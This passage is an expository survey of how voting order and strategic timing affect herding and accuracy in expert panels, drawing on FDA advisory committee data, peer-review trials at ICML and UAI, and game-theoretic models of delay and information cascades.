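If the panel needs unanimity to pass a proposal, the result is stronger and holds even if the members aren't equal. A member's vote then matters only if everyone else votes yes. A member voting in secret has to assume that they all do, while a member voting in turn has either seen every earlier member vote yes or knows that the proposal has already failed.

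Dekel and Piccione also warn against reading too much into a run of identical votes. In some of their best equilibria, the early voters follow their signals and the later ones all vote the same way, whatever their signals. This looks like a cascade, but the same strategies would have produced the same verdict in a simultaneous vote.

The equivalence fails in several circumstances:

- **Unequal information.** It then matters who voted which way, and a later voter can use that.
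- **More than two options.** A vote can matter in several ways, and early votes show which options are still in contention.
- **Richer signals.** Dekel and Piccione give an example with three voters and three possible signals, in which a "bad" signal proves that the proposal isn't worth adopting. If one member votes first, her "no" can warn the others, who then vote no even if their own signals are good. In a simultaneous vote they would have outvoted her.
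- **Votes used as a code.** Suppose a proposal is worth adopting only if all three members have good signals, but two votes are enough to pass it. The first member can vote *no* when her signal is good, so that both of the others must vote yes, and *yes* when it is bad, as an agreed sign for them to vote no. The panel then always decides correctly, which no simultaneous vote can achieve.

The theorem also leaves out discussion before the vote. Dekel and Piccione concede that members with a common goal could tell each other what they know, if talking takes little effort.

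Voting in turn still has risks, because bad voting patterns can survive in a sequence as well as good ones. Dekel and Piccione cite Fey and Wit, who found a second equilibrium for voters with a common goal, in which everyone follows the leading option once it is two votes ahead. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) likewise shows that herding can arise among people who care about what the others do as well as what they know. Sealed reports prevent members from following the leader, but they have bad equilibria of their own. For instance, if everyone always votes no, no single member can change the result by voting differently. Dekel and Piccione see no reason to expect such failures more often under one rule than the other. Still, a chair whose members are equally well informed and share a goal loses little by sealing their votes, and doing so protects the panel if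 they turn out to be less strategic than the theory assumes.

### Drug committees before and after 2007

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used both sequential and simultaneous voting in its advisory committees, the panels of outside specialists it convenes for its hardest decisions on drugs and medical devices. Until mid-2007, the chair called on members one at a time to announce their votes and reasons aloud. Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the tally. The agency wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones, and cited Banerjee's paper on herding among its reasons.

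Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how common herding had been. They conclude that around half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure is much smaller because a willing panelist herds only when earlier votes contradict her own assessment. Nobody recorded the panelists' private assessments, so both figures depend on the statistical model fitted to the votes. The data are extensive, though, with an earlier version of the work, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), drawing on more than ten thousand votes.

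*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, covers 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. Committees voted unanimously on about 45% of questions before the change and 26% after it. Adjusted for the product, the question and the make-up of the committee, the share fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

Less herding would explain this, but the researchers argue that the discussions changed as well. These committees usually talk for most of a day before they vote. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before giving her own can participate less, while one who must vote without hearing them has to find out beforehand what her colleagues know. The transcripts fit this account. The share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. The discussions also covered more varied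 subjects, as measured by how widely their words were spread in meaning. This greater variety statistically accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting rule is too small to distinguish from chance. That breakdown is uncertain because nobody randomly assigned committees to have varied discussions, and a difficult drug may produce both a varied discussion and a divided vote.

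The study also followed drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning the agency requires on a label.

| Outcome after approval | Voting in turn | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, given one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
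| Approved with a boxed warning, strengthened later | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67.2% of drugs before the change and 72.1% after it, so they hadn't just become stricter. But the later drugs had been on the market for less time, which left less time for problems to emerge. In an analysis that adjusts for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings is statistically significant, and it is based on just 20 warnings in total. The estimate for strengthened warnings is an increase.

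Every committee switched on the same day, so the researchers had no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest over the same years. The results held when the researchers controlled for conflicts and when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. They could not study good drugs that a committee wrongly turned down, because such drugs rarely reach the market.

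Under the new rule, members still vote a simple yes or no. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* addresses the concern that this hides their uncertainty, and looks for signs of uncertainty in the explanations they give after voting. These explanations come too late to influence anyone's vote.

### Who opens the discussion of a paper

The FDA's committees talk first and cast sealed votes at the end. At large computer science conferences, reviewers instead write independent reviews of a submitted paper and then discuss it online. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the person who opens such a discussion influences the outcome.

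A trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) involved 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 papers. It used borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed, since the first speaker should have the most influence there. For 755 papers, picked at random, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They made the second request to keep the mix of participants equal, so that only the order would differ. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

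The organisers couldn't force anyone to go first, but enough reviewers complied with their requests to make the two groups differ. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. On the six-point scale for papers, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, a difference of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.39).

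The outcomes hardly differed. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. The difference of −4 percentage points (interval −8 to +1, p = 0.104) is compatible with chance, and herding would have had the opposite effect, favouring papers with a positive opener. Reviewers' average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups (difference 0.00, interval −0.03 to 0.04). The openers' own scores moved towards their colleagues', falling by 0.10 if the favourable reviewer had been asked to start and rising by 0.20 if the unfavourable one had.

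The trial was big enough that its null result limits how large the effect could be. The requests changed who opened the discussion in about 44% of the papers. Even at the top of the interval, replacing the least favourable opener with the most favourable one would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by only two or three percentage points. In a preprint under the same title, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) report a stricter analysis of 937 papers, in which no reviewer was asked to take more than one role. The acceptance rates were 21% and 26% (interval for the difference −11 to 0), again opposite to the direction expected from herding.

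By the time anyone opened a discussion, though, every reviewer had submitted a written review with a score and could read everyone else's, so the opener had little new to say. The trial therefore tested speaking order after sealed reports. Its result is consistent with sealed reports protecting a panel from its first speaker, but it can't show that they were the reason, because every group of reviewers wrote reports before the discussion. Reviewing is also slow, analytical work, which may leave less room for snap deference, and senior organisers who could read the whole exchange made the final decision.

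Earlier laboratory studies did find that first speakers mattered. Stelmakh and colleagues describe one in which the first solution proposed to a group predicted its decision better than the average opinion in a survey of its members beforehand. Having people write down their opinions first may therefore not be enough to prevent the first speaker from influencing the group. However, the first speakers in that study had volunteered, and people who volunteer may be more forceful in general. In a later experiment, first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than volunteers.

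*Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, a conference abstract by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, concludes that peer review needs no specific measures against herding, which is more than the trial shows. ICML already had one such measure, independent reviews, and the result gives no reason to drop it.

The absence of herding also doesn't mean that the discussions improved the decisions. Reviewers' scores moved closer together in both groups, but Stelmakh and colleagues cite studies in which discussion increased agreement within each panel and not between panels. If the panels had been converging on the truth, agreement between them should have increased too.

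### Hiding names as well as opinions

Sealed reports hide what colleagues think, but members may still defer to rank once the discussion starts. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). They randomly split 701 submissions and the conference's reviewers into two halves. All reviewers first wrote independent reviews, then discussed each paper with its other reviewers, whose names were visible in only one of the halves.

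The researchers measured the influence of seniority using the 484 papers that had both senior and junior reviewers, counting doctoral students and postdocs as junior. For each paper, they checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision.

| Reviewer closest to the final decision | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only senior reviewers | 50% | 40% |
| Only junior reviewers | 25% | 29% |
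| Both | 25% | 31% |

Senior reviewers came out ahead in both halves of the trial, but by less when names were hidden (p = 0.04). Because this was one of several comparisons and the p-value is so close to the usual threshold, the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Junior reviewers posted about as often with names hidden (0.58 messages per paper) as with names visible (0.57), so the shift did not come from juniors speaking up more. Senior reviewers posted more when names were hidden, 0.49 messages per paper against 0.40. In the survey afterwards, the two groups reported feeling about equally comfortable with disagreeing. A language model rated the exchanges about equally polite, at 3.73 out of 5 with names hidden and 3.71 with names visible.

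The organiser who decided on each paper knew the reviewers' names in both halves. This is close to the arrangement supported by Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which the decision maker knows whose opinion she is weighing and the members don't hear one another. It is unknown whether this led to better decisions at UAI, because the trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. If senior reviewers are better judges, hiding their names from colleagues may have removed some useful information along with the undue deference.

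## What happens when members with their own stakes may wait?

When members can choose when to speak, they often have a reason to let someone else go first. Most models of this problem describe firms deciding whether to invest, but reviewers face much the same choice. Like Banerjee's diners, each member cares only about being right herself, but now she also loses something with every hour she waits.

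### What waiting is worth

Suppose two reviewers are right 80% and 65% of the time, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. A right answer is worth 1 now and 0.95 an hour from now. The stronger reviewer answers at once, because her colleague's answer can't outweigh her own judgment. If she waited, she would still be right 80% of the time, but the delay would cut her expected payoff from 0.80 to 0.76. The weaker reviewer waits, because she can expect 0.76 by copying her colleague an hour later and only 0.65 by answering now.

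As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey, members with better evidence have less to gain from watching others, and a member with perfect evidence has nothing to gain. The main attraction of free timing is therefore that it can bring the best-informed member forward even if the organiser does not know who she is.

But she considers only her own payoff and ignores the 0.11 that her colleague gains from her prompt answer. If waiting saved her even 0.05 worth of effort, she would rather let her colleague go first, although the two would then be worse off in total.

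### Copying the first mover

If everyone knows how accurate everyone else is, the most accurate member answers first and the rest copy her immediately. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, studied the case where members know only their own accuracy. Each member then waits only so long before answering, and the better her evidence, the shorter she is willing to wait. As time passes without an answer, everyone learns that nobody has very strong evidence. When someone finally answers, the others can tell from how long she waited how good her evidence is and that theirs is weaker, so they all copy her at once.

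The first statement is therefore as informative as a single statement can be, because the answer shows which way the speaker's evidence points and the timing shows how strong it is. Later statements add no information, so the panel is wrong whenever its best member is wrong. The table compares this outcome with those under the other two rules, assuming that a decision maker weighs each statement by the speaker's accuracy.

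| Panel | Free timing, all copy the first mover | Fixed order | Sealed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, right 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time | 80.0% | 85.2% (weakest first) | 85.4% |
| Five members, all right about 70% of the time | 70% | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| Twenty-one members, all right about 70% of the time | 70% | 84.5% | 97.4% |

Letting members choose when to speak works worst when their evidence is almost equally good. The first speaker's evidence is only slightly better than anyone else's, but that is enough for each colleague, comparing it with her own evidence alone, to prefer the first speaker's answer. In a fixed order, the second speaker would at least have revealed her evidence.

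Zhang's panel suffers two welfare losses. It bases its verdict on one person's signal, and it wastes time before getting that signal. The two losses tend to occur together, because when even the best evidence on the panel is weak, members wait longest and then copy a poor answer.

Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, found a gap in Zhang's argument. Universal copying is guaranteed only when the cost of investing is relatively high or low. Members still delay strategically in Cartwright's corrected version. The first column of the table is therefore best read as what happens if everyone copies, which free timing allows but doesn't guarantee.

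### When silence is bad news

Zhang's members choose between two answers, so a silent member probably has weak evidence, whichever answer it favors. On some panels, though, members can only object or keep quiet, so silence is evidence that there is nothing to object to.

Chamley and Gale (1994) analysed a problem of this kind in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. Some firms receive an opportunity to invest, and more do when conditions are good. Having an opportunity is therefore good news about conditions, and it is the only private signal a firm gets. A firm with an opportunity can invest now or wait to see how many others invest.

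The same reasoning applies to two reviewers who can each call for an investigation of a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding something suspicious if the system is unsafe and a 30% chance if it is safe, and she can call for an investigation only if she has such a finding. Whatever her colleague does, a call gives her a net payoff of 0.4 if the system is unsafe and −0.6 if it is safe. After a suspicious finding, she puts the chance that the system is unsafe at 70%, so calling immediately has an expected payoff of 0.1. If she knew that her colleague had a suspicious finding too, that chance would rise to 84.5% and the expected payoff to 0.245, while if she knew that her colleague had none, they would fall to 50% and −0.1.

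Suppose that waiting one round takes 10% off any payoff. If her colleague always called at once after a finding, a reviewer with a finding could wait, call only if her colleague had called, and earn 0.128 on average. She would therefore wait, since calling at once earns only 0.1. But her colleague reasons in the same way, and if both always wait, neither learns anything and calling at once is better. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each reviewer with a finding calls at once with probability 78% and otherwise waits. At that probability, waiting and calling at once have the same expected payoff.

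Sometimes both reviewers have findings and both wait. Each then sees that her colleague hasn't called and lowers her estimate of "unsafe" from 70% to 58%, just below the 60% that would justify a call. Neither calls, although the chance of "unsafe" given both findings is 84.5%. When reviewers may wait, 20% of unsafe systems get no call, compared with 9% when both must decide at once. Waiting also reduces false alarms, with 41% of safe systems getting at least one call instead of 51%.

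The reviewers gain nothing from being able to watch each other. In equilibrium, a reviewer with a finding earns 0.1 on average, the same as if she couldn't see her colleague. In Chamley and Gale's model generally, strategic delay uses up all the gains from learning, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes of the same title. A fixed order does better here, because the reviewer who has to go first still earns 0.1 and the second earns 0.128.

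Members may also queue without being told to. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Wang in which members are equally well informed and some act while the rest wait. If members are patient enough, they act one at a time, much as in a fixed order, until a cascade begins. Then everyone left either invests or waits forever.

How fast members can react matters a great deal. In the example, both reviewers would call at once if waiting a round reduced the payoff by more than about 30%. At the other extreme, Chamley and Gale show that when rounds are very short, the process ends very quickly and investment may collapse. A short wait barely reduces the payoff, so members are willing to act only if waiting would also teach them almost nothing. Information then comes out in small pieces, and a few quiet rounds can stop everyone from acting. *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* (Nica,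 2011) explains that the process ends so soon because at least one member must act in each round to keep it going, so a group of N members is finished after at most N rounds. As rounds get longer, the risk of herding disappears. A panel that takes objections once a day may therefore hear more of them than one whose members watch a live feed.

Adding members stops helping beyond some group size. Chamley and Gale find that the rate of investment then no longer depends on the number of players, and extra players just wait. A large group goes through a period of low activity that ends in either a surge or a collapse. According to the Ohio State notes, if its members are also very patient, they almost never make a bad investment but may miss a good one. In a panel that can only raise objections, the corresponding error is that nobody raises a justified objection.

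The bias towards too little investment depends on what members can do and know. The survey cites later work by Chamley in which every member can invest and has a direct signal of her own, and there the bias disappears. An organiser who treats silence as approval should therefore ask whether quiet members looked at the case and found nothing, or found something and were waiting for others to speak.

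### Graded answers

Silence can also help members give better answers. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) let members choose any point on a continuous scale, which rules out cascades both when members decide when to speak and when the order is fixed.

Suppose two reviewers must estimate how many days of repairs a system needs. Each has inspected one half, which needs anything from 0 to 10 days, all equally likely. One has found 8 days of work and the other 3. Under sealed reports, each would add 5 days, the average for the half she hasn't seen, and their estimates would be 13 and 8. Now suppose they may wait, and a reviewer who has found more work speaks sooner. When the reviewer with 8 days is ready to speak, her colleague is still silent, so the other half must need less than 8 days. She adds the new average of 4 and says 12. Her colleague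 can infer the 8 from this answer, adds her own 3, and says 11, which is correct.

Both reviewers used everything they knew, although their answers end up close together and an observer might suspect that the second had simply followed the first. Gul and Lundholm show that, for many ways of penalizing delay, the member with the most extreme evidence answers first, as happens here. According to the survey, they also find that in a group of two, the members tend to answer at nearly the same time, while in a larger group only the last two do. A burst of identical yes-or-no verdicts is therefore a better sign of copying than a set of similar estimates spread over time.

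### When the first move settles the question

In the models so far, members learn only from what others do, but sometimes members can also see how it turns out. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) opens with Werner Forssmann, a young German doctor who in 1929 pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his own heart. Most people thought this would be fatal. When he survived, every other doctor learned that it was safe without taking the risk.

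In Wagner's model, the first member to invest gains if the project is good and loses if it is bad, and everyone else learns which it is. This makes going second much more attractive, and it can lead less expert members to invest before more expert ones.

In a simple example, a project gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and each day of delay reduces the payoff by 1%. An optimistic, well-informed member thinks the project is good with probability 80%, so investing now is worth 0.6 to her and she loses 0.006 by waiting a day. Waiting helps her only if the project is bad (a 20% chance) and her colleague tries it that day. She is therefore willing to wait only if her colleague would invest in a bad project with a probability of at least 3% a day. Her less well-informed colleague thinks the project is good with probability 60%, and by the same calculation needs her to invest with a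 probability of only 0.5% a day. For both to be willing to wait, the minimum daily probability of investing is six times as high for the less informed member.

The gap can widen over time. The less informed member reveals more by not acting, because each day of inaction is more informative when she was likely to act. Her better-informed colleague reveals less of what she knows. When one member is optimistic enough to invest whatever her signal, Wagner finds equilibria in which she is certain to invest eventually, even if the project is bad. The group may then try too many bad projects, which mainly hurts its least informed members.

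The best-informed member can still go first if her evidence is so strong that her refusal to invest would discourage even the most optimistic of the others. She and the others then each act at once or not at all. Wagner therefore considers two outcomes plausible when differences in information are large. Either a well-informed member moves immediately, or there is a delay and a less informed member probably moves first, so a quick first move is better evidence of expertise than a late one.

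Wagner also shows that the delay is pure waste. Members could reach any pattern of investment without waiting if they agreed beforehand how strong a signal each of them needs to invest, and then decided in turn at the start.

### A rush or a long wait

The same panel under the same rule may behave in very different ways. *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023) studies a large group whose members each have one private signal and choose when to give one of two answers. A right answer is worth more the sooner a member gives it, but there is no extra reward for answering before the others. If members expected to learn a lot from each other soon, they would all wait, and nobody would answer. So information has to come out either slowly or imprecisely.

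The *rush equilibrium* reveals information imprecisely. One of the most confident members answers first, possibly after some delay, and everyone else immediately copies her. The rush sustains itself because copied answers contain no information, so nobody has a reason to wait for them.

The *slow equilibrium* is more accurate. Only the most confident members answer at first, one at a time and at long intervals, while the others wait. Each answer sets off a rapid wave of further answers. Hauser and colleagues show that this wave can end with almost everyone settling on a verdict that is very likely to be right, or with the evidence balanced and the remaining members waiting again. With enough members, the group almost certainly reaches the right verdict in the end.

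The proof that such an equilibrium exists starts with a rule that members cannot contradict their own signals until a certain number of people have answered. In a large enough group, this rule makes no difference, because a member who would like to copy loses almost nothing by waiting a moment longer and may learn a great deal.

In the slow equilibrium, the truth comes out just fast enough to make the most confident members willing to wait. Suppose they are 90% sure, a right answer is worth 1, and each hour takes 1% off that value. By waiting an hour, they lose 0.009. If the truth comes out in that hour, they go from 90% sure to certain, which gains them 0.1. The loss and the expected gain balance if the truth has a 9% chance of coming out each hour, so the average wait is about 11 hours. If the most confident members are only 70% sure, the chance is 2.3% an hour and the average wait is 43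 hours. In general, if each hour takes a fraction r off the value of a right answer and the most confident members are right with probability γ, the hourly rate is rγ/(1−γ). Hauser and colleagues' slides on their results give a higher rate, rγ/(1−γ)², but that calculation leaves out what a member gains when someone else's answer agrees with her signal.

If the highest confidence is 90%, the slow equilibrium gives members the right answer, but delay reduces its value by 10% on average. A rush that starts immediately avoids the delay but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Members receive 0.9 on average in both cases. An organiser, however, should much prefer the slow equilibrium if a wrong verdict would do great harm and a day's delay very little.

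The rule itself does not guarantee the slow equilibrium. An organiser can rule out most rushes by requiring members to publish their evidence along with their answers. Hauser and colleagues note that a rush can then occur only if one answer is already best for every member whatever her signal, but that delays remain. With a fixed order, by contrast, seeing everyone's evidence removes the loss entirely.

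These results may not hold for a panel. The slow equilibrium emerges as the number of members grows without limit, and five or nine reviewers may be too few for a wave to reveal the truth. The slides also only sketch the proofs, and the work was still being presented at seminars in 2026, with a talk by Välimäki scheduled in Toulouse that April. Who can see whose answers also matters. In *Network and timing effects in social learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024), even patient members fail to reach the best action when they observe one another along a line, but they reach it in certain branching networks.

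Murto and Välimäki also find that members act too late because they ignore what others could learn from their decisions, and that this delay eliminates most of the potential benefit of learning from one another.

### Reviewers who would rather not go first

A reviewer may wait for reasons that have little to do with learning. Reading a case takes work, and whoever speaks first may take the blame if the verdict is wrong. Some results of the investment models also apply to her. She ignores what her answer would teach her colleagues, so she waits too long, and they may copy the first answer.

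The link between speed and expertise may not carry over, because it depends on members losing something by waiting and on the best-informed member having the least to gain from it. In the earlier example, the two reviewers are right 80% and 65% of the time. If a right answer is worth 1 and only the first to speak is penalized for being wrong, the stronger reviewer gets an average of 0.80 minus a fifth of the penalty by going first, and 0.76 by going second. She therefore prefers to go second if the penalty is more than 0.2. The weaker reviewer already preferred to go second, so each waits for the other, and no one can infer anything about their evidence from their silence. Whoever speaks first may simply be the one who minds blame least or has the most pressing deadline.

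Letting members choose when to speak can also give them a reason to gather less information. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if members can see how much each has gathered, the less informed can have a strategic advantage because they get to wait. A reviewer who has visibly only skimmed the file can expect a better-prepared colleague to go first, then copy an answer better than her own would have been without doing the work.

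Concern for reputation can make an agent act earlier or later. *Optimal Stopping and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2026) models a single agent who learns over time whether an irreversible action will succeed and wants to appear good at learning. The agent acts too early when success looked unlikely from the start and too late when it looked likely. On a panel that usually finds systems safe, a reviewer with this motive might object on thin evidence, because spotting a rare problem would make her look skilled. Her early objection would then be weaker evidence than the same objection from someone who cared only about being right.

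## Can free timing beat a fixed order when the panel shares one goal?

When every member wants the panel's verdict to be right, waiting for one's own benefit no longer conflicts with informing one's colleagues. Members with strong evidence have reason to answer early, so that the others can use it, and those with weak evidence have reason to wait. The timing of an answer then shows how good the evidence behind it is, as in Zhang's model.

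*Voting with Endogenous Timing* (Schmieter, 2022) analyzes this question for a jury that votes in two rounds. In the first round, each juror either casts a final vote or waits without penalty. In the second, those who waited see how many votes each side has and must then vote.

### Three members who know their own strength

Suppose each of three reviewers is equally likely to be strong (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time). Each knows her own strength but not her colleagues'. The two possible verdicts are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the panel decides by majority vote.

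If all three vote at once, each is right 75% of the time on average, and the majority is right 84.4% of the time. In a two-round vote, the strong members vote first. The weak ones then vote for whichever verdict is ahead, or follow their own signals if neither is ahead.

| Strong members on the panel | How often this happens | Simultaneous vote correct | Strong first, weak follow |
|---|---|---|---|
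| 3 | 12.5% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| All panels | 100% | 84.4% | 88.4% |

The whole gain comes from panels with one strong member and two weak ones. In a simultaneous vote, the weak members can outvote the strong one. Under free timing they copy her, and they are right to, because her strength is 2.20 and theirs is 0.41 each. The two rules give different verdicts only when both weak members have signals against hers, which happens in 6.75% of all cases. She is right in four out of five of those cases.

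A fixed order can't match this. If the reviewers vote one at a time and the majority decides, even the best plan they could agree on beforehand is right only 84.4% of the time. A vote that shows which way a member's evidence points can't also show how strong that evidence is. If the weak members always abstained and a coin toss settled ties, accuracy would rise to 85.9%, but the panel would lose their evidence when it has nothing better.

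No rule could do better than 88.4% with these signals, but there is a simpler way to reach that figure. Each reviewer can submit a sealed answer marked "strong" or "weak", the same two levels of confidence that timing reveals in this example. If the marks are honest and accurate, an organiser who weighs the answers accordingly reaches the same verdict every time.

### Finer grades of evidence

In Schmieter's example, two jurors must both vote to convict, or the defendant goes free. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each juror has a signal that can take any value between 0 and 1 and equals the probability of guilt given her evidence alone.

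With a single round, each juror votes to convict if her signal is above 1/3, and the pair is right 79.6% of the time. The threshold is below one half because her vote matters only if the other juror votes to convict, which is itself evidence of guilt. With two rounds, the best equilibrium is:

- **Below 1/7:** vote to acquit at once, which settles the case.
- **From 1/7 to 3/7:** wait, then convict only if the other juror has already voted to convict.
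- **From 3/7 to 5/7:** wait, then vote to convict in any case.
- **Above 5/7:** vote to convict at once.

A juror with a signal of 0.6 knows from the start that she will vote to convict. She waits anyway, because an early vote would make her colleague think her evidence was stronger than it is.

The pair is now right 82.65% of the time. If the jurors could tell each other their probabilities, they would be right 83.3% of the time, so one extra round recovers about four-fifths of the accuracy lost by voting simultaneously. More rounds would let them share more information. If they could answer at any moment, their timing might even reveal their signals exactly, though Schmieter calls such a rich set of voting times a particularly strong assumption. Jurors could share as much without waiting by writing their probabilities on sealed forms.

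### Why free timing can only help a well-coordinated panel

Dekel and Piccione found that voting in turn is equivalent to voting at once when the order is preset. Schmieter proves that this equivalence breaks down when members choose their own round. He starts from the best simultaneous vote and moves the least certain "convict" voters to the second round, without changing how they vote. The verdict stays the same, but the early votes to convict now come only from jurors with stronger evidence. A juror who waits and sees those votes can sometimes do better by changing her vote.

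Since everyone has the same goal, a change that helps one member helps the whole panel. Schmieter uses the economist Andrew McLennan's theorem that when members share a goal, no member can gain by departing from the plan that is best for all of them. So the best plan for two rounds is an equilibrium, and it is strictly better than the best simultaneous vote.

The proof requires signals that differ in strength. The five equal reviewers in the opening example would gain nothing from a second round under majority rule, because they have no differences in strength to reveal.

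Schmieter's result on fixed orders is narrower than the one on simultaneous votes. He shows that free timing over two rounds beats any rule that assigns each member to one of the two rounds in advance. He doesn't compare free timing with a longer order in which members speak one by one. Members may also have to agree beforehand to play different roles to reach the better equilibrium. In his proof, one designated early voter stays silent only when she has extremely strong evidence for acquittal.

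Free timing can also make up for a badly chosen voting rule. Suppose five reviewers, each right 70% of the time, must all agree before a company can release a system. If they all vote their own signals at once, they unanimously approve a safe system only 16.8% of the time. With two rounds, reviewers who have "safe" signals can vote for release immediately while the others wait and count. If at least three have voted for release, the rest join them; otherwise, the rest block it. The panel then reaches the verdict a majority would have reached, and is right 83.7% of the time. Schmieter uses this construction to show that a large enough panel can almost always get the right verdict under any of the usual voting rules, whereas a simultaneous vote that requires unanimity can keep making mistakes however large the panel is.

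### Experts who care about their reputations

Free timing may beat a fixed order even without a shared goal. Demirbaş's thesis, *Information aggregation and the order of speech in debates*, also lets its two career-minded experts choose which of two periods to speak in, and the decision maker then learns more than under any fixed order. The model has only two experts with two-valued signals, so it is weak evidence about larger panels.

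Concern for reputation can tempt a weak member to vote early once colleagues take an early vote as a sign of strong evidence. But bluffing this way makes her less accurate. In the three-member example, she votes for the correct verdict 83% of the time if she waits and 60% if she votes early, and the extra mistakes will hurt her reputation when the truth comes out. Ticking "very confident" on a sealed form doesn't make her any less accurate, so timing may be harder to fake than a confidence score where members are keen to impress.

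### When every round costs something

Schmieter's jurors lose nothing by waiting, whereas *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2018) models two jurors who lose something with each round of discussion. They take turns proposing a verdict, and the case ends when two proposals in a row agree. One juror, the hawk, minds wrongful acquittals more, and the other, the dove, minds wrongful convictions more. Both would convict a defendant they knew to be guilty and acquit one they knew to be innocent.

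The hawk usually argues for conviction and the dove for acquittal until one of them gives in. Jurors with weak evidence give in first, so the longer a juror holds out, the stronger her evidence must be. Timing also reveals the strength of evidence in Schmieter's vote, but there the members with the best evidence commit first.

If two jurors differ only slightly on how bad each mistake would be, the one who concedes has come to agree with the verdict. If they differ a lot, or another round would be little trouble, she may concede because arguing is no longer worth it, while still thinking the verdict is wrong.

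Mild bias can improve the panel's judgment. When the hawk becomes slightly more hawkish, he argues longer for conviction. If both biases are small, the dove responds by arguing longer for acquittal. Each then learns more about the other's evidence before conceding, and in a long debate wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both become rarer. With larger biases, the dove gives in sooner, and wrongful convictions increase.

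The model also explains why a sensible member might keep defending a verdict she no longer believes. Suppose a reviewer started out 80% sure that a system is unsafe, but her colleague has argued "safe" for so long that he is probably surer than she is. If she had to decide alone now, she would say "safe". But he might be about to give in, which would show that his evidence was weaker than hers. If the delay from another round would do little harm, she should keep arguing "unsafe" to see whether he gives in. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues prove that this happens whenever members' biases and the harm from delay are small enough.

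Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues cite a companion result that any fixed deadline for discussion makes equally patient, unbiased jurors worse off, although deadlines generally help when jurors' interests conflict. In *A Conversational War of Attrition*, an early draft about jurors with identical goals, Bognar, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Smith (2008) likewise found that the longest conversation is the most efficient. They also found that the longer two jurors argue, the more likely it is that their combined evidence favours neither side. When each extra round does the jurors very little harm, their total loss from delay is about twice their loss from wrong verdicts.

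All this applies to two people who must agree, and even then speaking order has some effect. In the computations reported in *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition*, switching the first speaker reverses the verdict for some combinations of evidence, and the juror who proposes first has an advantage if the debate has no fixed end.

Holding out may also be a poor way to communicate. *Voting as a war of attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which groups had to reach a consensus while delay cost them money. Members who received feedback on the voting but couldn't talk chose the better option less often, and waited longer, than members who received no feedback. Letting them talk made up for the loss. The participants had different preferences, so the experiments don't show how people with a common goal would behave.

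### How the advantage can disappear

Schmieter's results describe the best equilibrium, but a panel may settle into a different one. If all three reviewers in the example vote in the first round, none gains by waiting, and the panel stays at 84.4%. Schmieter also describes equilibria in which jurors with the strongest evidence of guilt wait, so an early vote to convict can make a conviction less likely. Announcing who should vote early ought to help, since members with a common goal have no reason to ignore a good plan.

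Schmieter leaves out the cost of taking part but notes that it would tempt members to let others do the work. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model in which even a small cost makes large groups less accurate when they vote in a fixed order than when they vote simultaneously.

Members must also know how good their own evidence is. If each reviewer in the example misjudges whether she is strong or weak 10% of the time, and the others still follow whoever votes early, the panel's accuracy falls from 88.4% to 86.9%. If the error rate is above about 27%, the panel would do better to vote simultaneously. If members are only guessing at their own strength, accuracy with free timing is 80.9%. General overconfidence does less harm than random guessing. If every weak member thinks she is strong, everyone votes at once and accuracy is 84.4%.

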